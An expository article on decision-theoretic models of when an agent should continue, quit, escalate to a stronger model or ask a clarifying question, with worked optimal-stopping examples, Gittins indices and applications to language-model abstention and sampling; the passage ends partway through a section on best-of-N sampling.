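# When an agent should quit, continue or ask for help: decision-theoretic models

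## The decision to continue, quit or ask, and its basic terms

An agent partway through a task that is going badly can carry on, give up, start again or ask for help. The agent may be a student stuck on a proof, a firm with a failing product, a foraging animal or a computer program. Decision theory treats these cases as one kind of problem, in which each further step uses time, effort or money, may bring success, and gives the agent a little information about its prospects. The mathematics for such problems is optimal stopping theory, the study of when to take a final action if observations arrive one at a time.

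The theory began in statistics. Thomas Ferguson's standard textbook, *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, traces it to Abraham Wald's 1945 work on tests that end as soon as the data are clear enough, and to a 1952 paper in which Snell generalized the problem beyond statistics. In *Optimal Persistence Policies*, MacQueen and Miller (1960) stated the question of quitting in almost its present form, asking whether to begin a search and, once it has begun, whether to continue.

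### The terms

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from its first step to its last. The run's *state* at any moment is everything about it so far that affects what can happen next, such as the work done, the errors seen and the budget left. The agent usually cannot see everything that matters, especially whether it is able to do the task. It therefore holds a *belief*, which assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, and updates that belief as evidence comes in. Each step has a cost in money, time or computation, and success has a payoff.

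In the simplest version, the agent chooses between taking another step and stopping. Stopping can mean giving up, answering with what the agent has, or handing the task over to a person or a stronger system at a price. The *fallback value* is the expected net payoff of the best of these ways to stop. The *continuation value* is the expected net payoff of taking at least one more step and choosing well afterwards. Because the agent can still quit after that step, the continuation value is never lower than the value of continuing to the end no matter what, and it can be much higher.

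A *stopping rule* determines, from what the agent has seen so far, whether it stops now or takes another step. "Quit one step before things go wrong" is not a stopping rule, because the agent would have to know the future to follow it. Ferguson also allows randomized rules, under which the agent stops with some probability, but he shows that some rule without randomization does just as well.

### The recursion and how to solve it

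Write V for the value of being in a given state and choosing well from there on, F for the fallback value and c for the cost of a step. Then

$$V(\text{state}) = \max\{\,F(\text{state}),\;\; E[V(\text{next state})] - c\,\}$$

where E stands for the average over what the next step may bring. The second term in the braces is the continuation value, and the agent should stop when the first term is at least as large. Economists know this as a Bellman equation. The textbook chapter QuantEcon's *Optimal Stopping* applies it to a firm that can stay in business or sell its assets for scrap. The firm should close when its continuation value falls below the scrap value. A firm with this choice is worth at least as much as one that must carry on for ever, since carrying on for ever is one of the policies open to it.

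V appears on both sides of the equation, but backward induction can solve for it by starting at the last possible stage. The agent can't continue past that stage, so V there is the payoff for stopping. That payoff is used to calculate the continuation value one stage earlier, and then V at that stage, and so on back to the start.

The lecture slides *Optimal Stopping*, which follow Ferguson, give the example of a seller who will see three offers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and cannot go back to one she has refused. If she reaches the third offer she must take it, and it is worth 1/2 on average. So she should accept the second only if it is above 1/2, which gives her an expected price of 5/8 when two offers are left. She should therefore accept the first only if it is above 5/8, and her expected price for the whole sale is 89/128, or about 0.70.

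The method is exact but can be infeasible in practice. In the chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, Ferguson notes that if each observation can take ten values and there are twenty stages, a computer cannot store a value for every possible history. The method becomes manageable when a short summary can replace the history. For an agent that keeps failing at a task, the summary can be just the number of failures.

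### A worked example

An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to being able to solve a task. If it can, each step succeeds with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier steps. If it can't, no step succeeds. Each step subtracts 5 from the agent's total reward. Success adds 100 and ends the run, while quitting adds nothing, so the fallback value is 0.

Failure is evidence. The first step was bound to fail if the task is beyond the agent, and had a probability of 0.8 of failing if it is not. By Bayes' rule a failure therefore multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by 0.8. They start at 1 to 1, so after n failures the belief is

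$$p_n = \frac{0.8^n}{1 + 0.8^n}$$

The *hazard*, the probability that a run succeeds at the next step given that it has not succeeded yet, is 0.2 times this belief. One more step brings in 100 × 0.2 × pₙ = 20pₙ on average and costs 5, so it pays for itself only while the belief exceeds 0.25. The recursion becomes

$$V_n = \max\{\,0,\;\; 20p_n - 5 + (1 - 0.2p_n)\,V_{n+1}\,\}$$

There is no deadline here, so backward induction starts from the belief after five failures. That belief is 0.247, and further failures can only lower it, so every later step has an expected loss. Quitting is therefore best, and V₅ = 0. The earlier values follow from it: V₄ is 0.81, V₃ is 1.77 + 0.932 × 0.81 = 2.53, and so on up the table.

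| Failures so far | Belief that the task is solvable | Hazard | Expected gain from one more step | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | +5.00 | 12.71 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.089 | +3.89 | 8.57 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.078 | +2.80 | 5.14 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 0.068 | +1.77 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 0.058 | +0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.247 | 0.049 | −0.06 | 0 |

The agent should start, and quit after the fifth failure. Under this rule it succeeds in 33.6% of runs and takes 4.18 steps on average, so its expected net value is 33.6 − 20.9 = 12.7. This direct count matches the figure at the top of the last column.

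The best rule still produces many *false stops*, in which the agent gives up on a task it could have solved. A solvable task is still unsolved after five steps with probability 0.8⁵, so the agent abandons about 33% of solvable tasks. To avoid false stops entirely, the agent would have to work forever on the impossible tasks.

Small errors in timing reduce the value only slightly. At the outset, quitting after the fourth failure is worth 12.14 and quitting after the sixth is worth 12.67, compared with 12.71 for the optimum. Large errors reduce it much more. Waiting for ten failures lowers the value to 8.47, and waiting for twenty results in a loss of 12.93.

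If the hazard on a solvable task is h and success is worth R, another step is worth taking while the agent's belief that the task is solvable exceeds c / (h(R − F)). Raising the fallback value F from 0 to 20 raises this threshold to 0.3125, so the agent should stop after the fourth failure.

As an agent's skill increases, the number of failures it should accept before quitting first rises and then falls. An agent with a 0.1 chance of success per step on solvable tasks gains nothing by starting. At 0.2 it should quit after five failures, at 0.5 after four, and at 0.9 after two. A more skilled agent has more to gain from each step, but each failure is also stronger evidence that the task is unsolvable, and beyond some point this second effect is larger.

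Economists use the same structure to model research funding. Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, model a project whose completion time and eventual success are both uncertain. They find that funding ends earlier than the efficient stopping time when an entrepreneur and an investor each pursue their own interest. Economists in this field use the solution to a problem like the one above as a benchmark and study why real arrangements depart from it.

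### When looking one step ahead is enough

The threshold of 0.25 came from comparing stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. Ferguson calls this the one-stage look-ahead rule. It ignores everything beyond the next step, so its success in the example needs an explanation.

This is because the problem is *monotone*, a notion Chow and Robbins introduced in 1961. A stopping problem is monotone if, once the look-ahead rule calls for stopping, it would call for stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observed in between. In the quitting example, the belief can only fall until a success ends the run, so once a step is not worth its cost, no later step will be.

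For a problem with a last stage, we can prove that the rule is then optimal by working backward from the end. If the rule calls for stopping now, monotonicity means that it would also call for stopping at every later stage, including the one just before the last. Only one step remains at that stage, so looking one step ahead covers everything that could follow. Stopping there is therefore optimal, and the value of that stage is the payoff for stopping. One stage earlier, the best alternative to stopping is then to stop one step later, which is the comparison the rule makes, so stopping is optimal there too. Repeating this argument back to the present shows that stopping now is optimal. Problems without a last stage need an extra condition. Ferguson proves that it holds when the payoff is a bounded reward minus a cost that never decreases, provided that the payoff for never stopping reflects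 the accumulated costs. The quitting example meets these requirements.

The same method applies to proofreading. In the version Ferguson solves, a proofreader pays for each reading and for each misprint left in the text. The proofreader should stop when the misprints the next reading is expected to catch would cost less than the reading itself. Each reading leaves fewer misprints to find. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* (2017) traces solutions of some "modern" stopping problems directly to this method.

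The look-ahead rule can stop too early when a later step may bring good news. When it calls for continuing, however, continuing is right (provided an optimal rule exists), because at least one plan that continues does as well as stopping at once. In a small example from Ferguson, the payoff for stopping is 1 now, 0 after one step, 2 after two steps and 0 ever after. The rule compares only the 1 and the 0, so it stops immediately and misses the 2.

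The same thing can happen to the agent in the worked example. Suppose that after its fifth failure it can run a test, at a cost of 5, that shows for certain whether the task is solvable. The test earns nothing, so an agent looking one step ahead refuses it and quits. But with probability 0.247 the test shows that the task is solvable. Solving it then takes five steps on average, at a cost of 25, for a payoff of 100 and an expected net gain of 75. The test is therefore worth 0.247 × 75 − 5 = 13.5, more than the task was worth at the start. Monotonicity fails because a good result would raise the agent's belief that the task is solvable to 1 and make further steps worth taking.

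A formula in the lecture notes *Optimal stopping* isolates what the short view leaves out. Let B be the full benefit of continuing rather than stopping, M the benefit of exactly one more step, and B′ the value that B will have after that step. In terms of payoffs,

$$B = M + E[\max(B', 0)]$$

The last term is the value of being able to continue after the next step if the prospects look better by then. It is never negative. In a monotone problem it is zero once M prescribes stopping, but in other problems it can exceed a loss on the next step.

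How much this matters depends on the problem. Suppose the seller now has no limit on the number of offers but pays 0.02 to see each one. Ferguson shows that without recall of past offers this sale is not monotone, since a poor offer may follow a good one. A seller who looks only one step ahead accepts anything above 0.48, the average offer minus the cost of seeing it. The optimal rule is to accept only offers of at least 0.8. Its expected net return is 0.8, against about 0.70 for the one-step rule.

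### Why past spending drops out

The recursion does not include what the agent has already spent. Suppose the total so far is S. If the agent stops now, it ends with F − S, and if it continues, it ends, on average, with its continuation value minus S. Subtracting S from both values does not change which is larger. This is the formal reason for ignoring *sunk costs*, costs already paid that no present choice can recover, though people often fail to ignore them.

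Ferguson's chapter *Applications* shows this for the seller. Once she has turned an offer down, she has lost it and paid its cost, so her position is "just like starting the problem over again". If holding out for 0.8 was right on the first day, it is still right on the hundredth. She knew the distribution of offers from the start, so she learns nothing from a run of poor ones.

In the worked example, the agent's past affects its decision only through what its failures teach it. Ferguson derives the general form for an observer who pays c per observation to find out which of two hypotheses is true. After n observations, the lowest expected total cost is nc plus the lowest expected cost of a fresh problem that starts from the observer's present belief. Because nc is the same whatever the observer does next, only the belief affects the choice.

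One agent has failed five times and spent 25. Another paid 500 for a software licence before it began and has since failed four times, for a total of 520. The first should quit, but the second should take another step because it has seen one fewer failure, so its belief is 0.291 instead of 0.247. The money spent on the licence does not affect the decision.

The argument assumes that costs add up and that past spending doesn't affect the agent's future options. If the agent has a fixed budget, past steps have used some of it, so the state should include the amount left. If losses hurt more when the agent is poorer, S no longer cancels, because losing another 5 matters more after losing 500 than after losing 25.

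## When to quit or ask for help during a run

The agent in the worked example could only take another step or quit, and quitting was worth 0. Suppose it can also stop by handing the task to someone more capable. If a solved task is worth 100 and the helper charges 30 and solves 60% of tasks, handing over is worth 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 on average. This is better than quitting, so the fallback value rises from 0 to 30.

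With a helper available, another step is worth taking only while the agent's belief that the task is solvable exceeds 5 / (0.2 × (100 − 30)) = 0.357. The belief is 0.390 after two failures and 0.339 after three, so the agent should ask for help after the third failure, two steps before it would quit without a helper. Under this policy, the task is worth 33.48 at the start, compared with 12.71 without a helper and 30 if the agent asks immediately.

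The agent now gives up on about half of the tasks it could have solved, up from a third, but this matters less because the helper solves most of them. If help were cheaper or better, the agent should ask even earlier. Once help is worth more than 50, the threshold exceeds the agent's initial belief of 0.5, so the agent should hand the task over without trying.

### A helper that fails on the same tasks

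The figure of 30 assumes that the helper is equally likely to succeed whether or not the agent can do the task. There is some evidence against this for AI helpers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more with accurate models and with models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

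*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) measures this more directly by testing a small model and a larger one from the same family on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks, but only 54 of the 97 (55.7%) that the small model had failed. It must therefore have solved 154 of the other 160. An agent that used the larger model's overall success rate to decide when to ask for help would overestimate the benefit of asking, because the tasks it hands over are mostly ones it expects to fail.

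To see what this does to the stopping rule, consider what a further step can change. It matters only if it succeeds, which can happen only on a task the agent is able to solve. The agent then earns 100 instead of what the helper would have brought in on that same task. As long as help is better than quitting, the agent should therefore continue while its belief exceeds

$$\frac{c}{h\,(R - F_1)}$$

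where F₁ is the value of help on tasks that the agent can solve. The helper's record on the other tasks doesn't enter this threshold, but it does affect whether help is worth its price at all. The table compares four helpers who all charge 30.

| Helper's success rate when the agent can solve the task | Helper's success rate when it cannot | Belief threshold | Best time to ask | Value of the task at the outset |
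|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.357 | After the third failure | 33.48 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.357 | After the third failure | 13.48 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.625 | At once | 30.00 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.313 | After the fourth failure | 36.24 |

The 60%/20% helper adds less than 1 to what the agent could achieve alone. After three failures its help is worth only about 3.5, and after five its value is negative, so an agent that has waited that long should quit instead of asking. The 90%/30% helper starts with the same average success rate as the 60%/60% one, but the agent should ask it immediately. This helper is much more likely than the agent to succeed on the tasks where the agent has a chance, so the agent's own attempts mostly waste steps. The 50%/70% helper does better on the tasks where the agent is weakest, so the agent should try a little longer before asking.

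Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the corresponding result for a single decision. In a cascade, a classifier either answers or passes the input to a second one that uses more compute. The best rule passes an input on when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than a penalty for the extra compute. Many real systems look only at the first classifier's confidence. This is enough if the second has the same error rate on every input, because lower confidence then always means a larger gain from passing the input on. Relying on confidence alone can fail badly if the second is a specialist, since the first may be unsure about inputs on which the specialist is even worse. It also wastes compute on inputs where neither can beat chance. An agent deciding whether to ask for help therefore needs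 to estimate the helper's chance of success on the task as well as its own.

### Abstaining partway through an answer

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a fallback value to language models that reason in text before answering. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and may abstain before any token. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Abstaining scores the fallback value, a fixed amount in between that represents what a person or a stronger system would then achieve. The value of continuing is the probability, given the text so far, that the final answer will be right if the model carries on to the end. The rule is to abstain as soon as this probability falls below the fallback value.

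If the agent knows these values exactly, the rule never does worse on average than always answering, because it stops a run only when the expected payoff is below the fallback, and the agent then gets the fallback instead. It does strictly better if the model can reach a prefix whose value is below the fallback. It also does at least as well as checking the value only once, before the first token, because it includes that check and the later checks never lower the expected payoff.

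A single check later in the run is harder for the rule to beat. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.3 and a run's value has dropped to 0.25. Over the next fifty tokens, the model will find the key step with probability 0.2, which would raise the value to 0.9. Otherwise the value will fall to 0.0875. The average is still 0.25, which is less than the fallback, so the rule abstains now and collects 0.3. An agent that waited for the fifty tokens would continue if the value rose and abstain if it fell, for an average of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

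The difference of 0.12 is the *option value of waiting*. The rule leaves it out because it compares the fallback with the value of always continuing to the end, rather than with the continuation value. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule can fall short of a single later check by at most the "recovery surplus", their term for the expected amount by which abandoned runs would have recovered above the fallback. If a run that has dropped below the fallback can't climb back above it by the later check, the surplus is zero and their rule is at least as good as that check.

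The rule is also provably optimal when the underlying model already writes the best text it could, but this theorem is less useful than it sounds.

 

In the proof, such a model's chance of answering correctly stays the same as it writes, so the rule abstains before the first token or not at all. The theorem is therefore little help in deciding whether to quit midway. The payoff also includes no penalty for using tokens, so waiting for another token has no downside unless the text might end there. The practical reason to stop early is to save computation, which the experiments measure separately.

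Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to read a model's internal state at each token and estimate the probability that the final answer would be right. They compared their rule with methods that decide before the first token or at one fixed position. The main measure was selective accuracy, the share of right answers among the problems that the model did not abandon. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3 gets 16% right if it answers everything and Qwen2.5 gets 43%. The results below are for thresholds set so that the models abandoned 90% of problems.

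| Model | Always answering | Best method deciding before the first token | Best method deciding at token 100 | Deciding at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The rule also did better at every other abstention rate tested, both on these problems and on easier school mathematics. This suggests that the extra checks gain more than is lost by abandoning runs that would have recovered, although the paper describes the choice of token 100 as arbitrary. At 90% abstention, abandoned runs had on average gone less than 15% of their full length.

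Selective accuracy doesn't count false stops, and there are many at this abstention rate. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would get 16 right if it answered them all. Under the rule it answers 10 and gets about 6 right, so it loses about 10 right answers. Qwen2.5 loses about 34 of its 43. Abstaining this often is better than always answering only if the fallback is worth more than about 0.11 of a right answer for Phi-3 and 0.38 for Qwen2.5. A competent human expert would easily exceed both thresholds at a low enough price, but a refusal with no further help would not reach either.

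The fallback is also the same for every problem and every prefix. Davidov and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest letting the fallback vary with the state of the run, which the helpers in the table above require.

### Escalating to a stronger model

In Shaikh's model, a junior model writes an answer in T steps, each costing κ. At any step it can escalate by handing the task to a senior model, which has a one-off cost of γ and is right with probability q. A wrong final answer costs L. Each step produces a signal, such as the junior's uncertainty about its next token, which the junior uses to update its belief b that its finished answer would be right. These signals can raise or lower b, unlike in the worked example, where every failure was bad news.

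Suppose the junior is at step t and considers only two plans, escalating now or finishing alone. Escalating costs γ plus an expected loss of (1 − q)L from the senior's errors. Finishing costs κ for each of the T − t remaining steps plus an expected loss of (1 − b)L. Escalating is cheaper when

$$\gamma + (1-q)L < (T-t)\kappa + (1-b)L$$

and solving for b gives the rule to escalate when

$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

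The threshold is higher when the senior is more reliable, when the penalty for asking for help is small relative to the penalty for an error, and when many penalized steps remain. Shaikh calls this rule myopic. Unlike the one-stage rule of the previous section, it looks ahead to the end of the run, but it ignores the option of finishing a few more steps before escalating.

The full solution includes that possibility. Write Cₜ(b) for the lowest expected cost from step t onwards. At the last step the junior must either escalate or submit its answer, so

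$$C_T(b) = \min\{\gamma + (1-q)L,\;\; (1-b)L\}$$

and at every earlier step

$$C_t(b) = \min\{\gamma + (1-q)L,\;\; \kappa + E[C_{t+1}(b')]\}$$

where b′ is the belief after the next signal. Backward induction solves this as before, with costs to minimize in place of payoffs to maximize. Shaikh proves that the solution is again a threshold at each step. The cost of escalating is the same at every belief, whereas a higher belief now makes high beliefs later more likely and so lowers the expected cost of continuing.

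In Shaikh's simulation, L is 1, γ is 0.15, q is 0.9, κ is 0.002 and a run has 40 steps. Escalating therefore has a total expected loss of 0.25. A junior with one step left and a belief of 0.75 would have the same expected loss if it submitted its answer now. Suppose the last signal will move its belief to 0.95 or 0.55 with equal probability. If the belief rises, the junior submits, with an expected loss of 0.05. If it falls, the junior escalates, with an expected loss of 0.25. The average is 0.15, plus only 0.002 for the signal. The junior's average belief is still 0.75, so waiting hasn't made its answer more likely to be right. The expected loss is lower because the junior can decide whether to submit or escalate after seeing the signal.

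The myopic rule leaves out this gain at every step. Its threshold at the first step is 0.75 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828, while the junior's belief before any signal is 0.6. Only a strongly favorable signal can raise the belief that far, and in 62% of runs the junior escalates after a single token. The optimal threshold starts near 0.02 and rises only to about 0.08 before jumping to 0.75 at the last step. Under the optimal rule, the junior gives up early only when it is almost certain to fail, and otherwise finishes its draft before deciding whether to escalate.

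| Policy in the simulation | Right answers | Computing and escalation cost per task | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Senior alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Myopic threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | not given |
| Dynamic program | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The dynamic program incurs lower penalties and is more accurate than the myopic rule, but a constant threshold tuned by trial and error does almost as well. The myopic rule's mistake also depends on the penalty per step being small. When Shaikh raised that penalty tenfold, to 0.02, finishing a run from the start incurred a penalty of about 0.8, and the optimal policy was to escalate at almost any belief during the first half of the run.

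The absolute accuracies deserve little weight. They exceed the senior's own because the simulated senior is right 90% of the time regardless of difficulty, so the junior can keep the tasks on which its confidence is high and hand over the rest with a 90% chance of success on each. Shaikh makes the same point. The programming tasks described earlier show that a real senior can depart far from this assumption. On those 257 tasks, the best possible division of labour between the two models would have achieved 83.3%.

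Shaikh's test on real models used the same programming tasks. The junior escalated whenever its belief fell below a constant threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it handed 37% of tasks to the senior, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%, and the two models together wrote slightly fewer tokens than the junior would have alone. A policy that let the junior finish every answer before deciding needed 1.41 times as many tokens as the junior alone to reach 75%. Senior and junior tokens count equally in these figures, but the senior is nearly five times as large, so the actual reduction in computation is smaller.

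This supports stopping early over waiting for a complete answer, but it doesn't test the dynamic program, because the threshold never changed during a run. The work is a single-author preprint that withdraws two mathematical claims from an earlier draft. Its experiment was run once, with one pair of models and one set of tasks. The derivations above are short enough to check by hand, but how much they help in practice depends on how accurate the junior's belief is. Shaikh's bound on the losses grows with the error in that belief.

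### Asking one question and carrying on

An agent can also ask for limited help and then continue. For example, it might ask which of two files the user meant. This kind of request doesn't end the run, so it counts as another step rather than as part of the fallback value. It is worthwhile if the expected value of the agent's position after the answer, minus the penalty for asking, exceeds the value of its position now.

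In the running example, suppose a question to the user would reveal whether the agent can solve the task. If it can, carrying on is worth 75, as calculated in the previous section. If it can't, the agent should hand the task to the original helper, which is worth 30. Before the first step, the average of these two values is 52.5, compared with 33.48 without the question, so the agent should pay up to 19 for an answer. After three failures, the answer is worth only 15. If the question costs 5, an agent that intends to ask it should do so at the start, although the best time to hand over the whole task is after the third failure.

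Several recent systems use this calculation to decide whether a language model should interrupt its user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) considers that the user may be able to correct a mistake afterwards, which can make acting on a guess better than asking. The burden a question places on the user is harder to determine than the amount of computation an agent uses. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies a penalty for each question and further penalties for questions that are hard to read or unnecessary.

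The answer can also lose value if it arrives after the agent has built on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from a task and supplying it at a chosen point in the run. On a set of short tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. Learning it 10% of the way through the run raised this to 78%, close to the 80% for agents that had it from the start. The success rate fell to 50% when agents learned the goal 30% of the way through, and to 39% when they learned it 70% of the way through, no better than never learning it. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

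The steep decline may be particular to those tasks, where a wrong start uses up most of a short run. On software repair tasks, Gulati and colleagues found that agents given the goal 70% of the way through still succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 46% without it. The results for goals come from small samples, with 18 combinations of task and model for tool use and 21 for software repair. The agents also received the answers without asking and with no penalty for interrupting, so an agent deciding whether to ask would still have to subtract the burden of the interruption from the benefit.

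## Choosing among several attempts: reservation values and Gittins indices

So far we have assumed that the agent has one line of work and a fallback. Often it has several lines of work, such as two methods for a proof, a cheap model and an expensive one, or as many samples from one model as it is willing to pay for. Abandoning one attempt then means moving on to another, so the agent has to choose the order of its attempts as well as when to stop.

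### Pandora's box

The economist Martin Weitzman posed the standard version of this problem in 1979. An agent faces several closed boxes. Opening a box has a known cost c and reveals a prize X. The agent knows the probabilities of the possible prizes in advance, and the prizes are independent. It can open boxes in any order and stop at any time, but it keeps only one of the prizes it has found. Its payoff is that prize minus the total cost of the boxes it opened.

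Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value* σ, the sure payoff at which an agent is indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. An agent that already holds σ gains X − σ if the prize is better and nothing if it is worse, because it can still keep σ. The reservation value therefore solves

$$E[\max(X-\sigma,\,0)] = c$$

The left side falls as σ rises, so the equation has only one solution. The rule is to open boxes in decreasing order of σ and stop when the best prize found so far exceeds the σ of every closed box.

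Suppose attempt A costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3, while attempt B costs 4 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth nothing. For an attempt with success probability p and cost c, the equation becomes p(10 − σ) = c, so σ = 10 − c/p. This is 6.67 for A and 5 for B, so the agent should try A first, even though B has the higher expected net value on its own (8 − 4 = 4, against 3 − 1 = 2 for A).

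The agent has an 86% chance of at least one success in either order, but the expected cost differs. Starting with A costs 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 on average, and starting with B costs 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Starting with A is therefore worth 4.8, and starting with B is worth 4.4. This ranking depends on having probabilities that can be compared across the two attempts. If A's true chance of success were below 0.2, it would be better to start with B.

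A fallback works like a box that is already open. If asking for help is worth 6, which is more than B's reservation value but less than A's, the agent should try A and, if A fails, ask for help without trying B.

The one-stage look-ahead rule can put attempts in the wrong order. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which the agent already holds a prize of 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. Opening one box and then stopping has an expected gain of 1 for the first box and 0.6 for the second, so an agent following the rule starts with the first. But the second box has the higher reservation value, 13 compared with 12, and starting with it gives a higher expected payoff, 11.4 compared with 11.3. An agent that starts with the first box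 stops if it finds 14, so half the time it never opens the second.

### Why the rule is optimal

Suppose an investor pays to open each box and, if the agent takes the prize from that box, receives any part of it above σ. By the definition of σ, the investor on average breaks even if the agent always takes a prize that exceeds its box's reservation value, and loses money if the agent sometimes leaves such a prize behind.

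The agent now pays nothing to open boxes, and it receives a capped prize, the smaller of X and σ, from the box it chooses. It can receive at most the highest capped prize among all the boxes. The original payoff is the sum of the agent's and the investor's shares, and the investor never makes a profit on average, so the original payoff can't exceed the agent's share on average. No strategy can therefore be worth more than the expected value of the highest capped prize.

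Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. The agent opens boxes in decreasing order of σ, so a prize that exceeds its own box's σ also exceeds the σ of every closed box. The agent therefore stops and takes it, and the investor breaks even. The agent also ends up with the highest capped prize, because the σ of every closed box is below both the prize it takes and the σ of the box that prize came from, and any prize it passed over earlier was too small to stop the search.

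In the example, the capped prizes are 6.67 with probability 0.3 for A and 5 with probability 0.8 for B. The expected value of the higher capped prize is 0.3 × 6.67 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 5 = 4.8, which matches the direct calculation. An agent that starts with B takes a capped prize of 5 instead of 6.67 whenever both attempts would succeed. This happens 24% of the time and accounts for the loss of 0.4.

The argument uses the independence of the prizes in one step, to show that the investor breaks even. The agent decides whether to open a box after seeing other prizes, so this result requires that those prizes carry no information about the one inside.

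### Attempts that can be paused

Opening a box takes one step, but attempting a proof takes many, and the agent gets some idea along the way of how the attempt is going. The agent can also set the attempt aside and return to it later. The statistician John Gittins solved this more general problem in work that began before Weitzman's.

To define his index, consider one attempt on its own, in its current state s. Suppose the agent can abandon it at any time for a fixed retirement payment α. If α is high, the agent should retire at once. If α is low, the agent should continue and retire only if the attempt goes badly. The *Gittins index* is the payment at which retiring now and taking at least one more step are equally good. If V(s, α) is the value of the best plan when retirement is available, then

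$$G(s) = \min\{\alpha : V(s,\alpha)=\alpha\}$$

The retirement payment represents everything else the agent could do. For a closed box, the index equals the reservation value, and for a finished attempt it equals the value of the result. The agent should always work on the attempt with the highest index, or take its result if it is finished.

Suppose B now has two steps. The first costs 0.5 and goes well half the time, after which finishing costs 2 and always succeeds. If the first step goes badly, finishing costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.6. B still costs 4 on average and succeeds with probability 0.8. An agent offered a retirement payment of α would finish B after a good first step, for a gain of 8, and retire after a bad one. At the index, starting B and retiring are equally good, so α = −0.5 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5α, which gives α = 7.

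| State of the attempt | Gittins index |
|---|---|
| A, not started | 6.67 |
| B, not started | 7 |
| B, after a good first step | 8 |
| B, after a bad first step | 1.67 |

The agent should now start with B. If the first step goes badly, it should pause B, try A, and return to B only if A fails. This plan is worth 4.85, compared with 4.8 for starting with A. The gain is small, but B's index has risen from 5 to 7 without any change in its average cost or chance of success. The index rises because an early sign of trouble lets the agent postpone the high-cost way of finishing B until A has failed.

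Scully and Terenin prove that a policy is optimal if and only if it always selects an attempt with the highest index. The theorem assumes that the attempts are independent and that each changes only while the agent is working on it. The agent must work on one attempt at a time, know the probabilities, and choose only which attempt to advance, not how. Costs must be either added up without discounting or discounted at a constant rate over time. The result also holds if the agent needs several finished attempts instead of one, as long as costs are not discounted.

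Under these conditions, the agent can calculate each index without considering the other attempts. Five attempts with 100 possible states each have ten billion joint states, but the agent can find their indices by solving five separate problems with 100 states each. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) computes a table in advance, so that finding each index during use takes one lookup.

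Some attempts, such as a patch to code that other people are editing, change while the agent is not working on them. Choosing among such attempts is a restless bandit problem. The usual substitute for the Gittins index in these problems, the Whittle index, has much weaker guarantees.

A different problem arises when an agent can choose how to advance an attempt. Suppose it has a draft that is right with probability 0.8 and can test it for 1 before submitting it. If it has no alternative, it should submit the draft untested for an expected payoff of 8, because testing would lower this to 7. If help worth 6 is available when the test fails, testing is better, with an expected payoff of 8 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2. Whether to test the draft therefore depends on the other options, so a single number for the draft is no longer enough. Scully and Terenin report that finding the best strategy is NP-hard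 when an agent may take a box without opening it, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Most known approximations still use the Gittins index as a component.

In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025) apply the index to a language model's partly written chains of reasoning. They trained a small add-on network to predict the probability p that the answer will be right after t more tokens. If a right answer is worth 1 and each token reduces the payoff by λ, the index is the highest value of 1 − λt/p over all t. This is the formula 10 − c/p with a prize of 1 and c = λt. At each turn, the system extends the chain with the highest index, and it stops when no index exceeds the estimated value of the best answer so far.

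Zabounidis and colleagues compared their method with DeepConf on competition mathematics. DeepConf uses the model's own confidence to stop chains and select answers. At the largest budgets, their method was 7.5 to 13.9 percentage points more accurate than the best version of DeepConf, depending on model size. Switching between unfinished chains helped only with budgets above about 50,000 tokens. Below 25,000, it was better to finish each chain before deciding whether to start another.

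The formula assumes that the system commits to generating all of the next t tokens. It therefore omits the value of being able to abandon a chain partway through, which raised B's index from 5 to 7. The network was also sometimes overconfident, so the system kept sampling when it should have stopped.

### Adaptive stopping and best-of-N sampling

A common way to improve a language model's output is *best-of-N sampling*. The model writes N answers, and the system keeps the one that scores highest under a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because N is fixed, the system continues sampling even after it has found an excellent answer.

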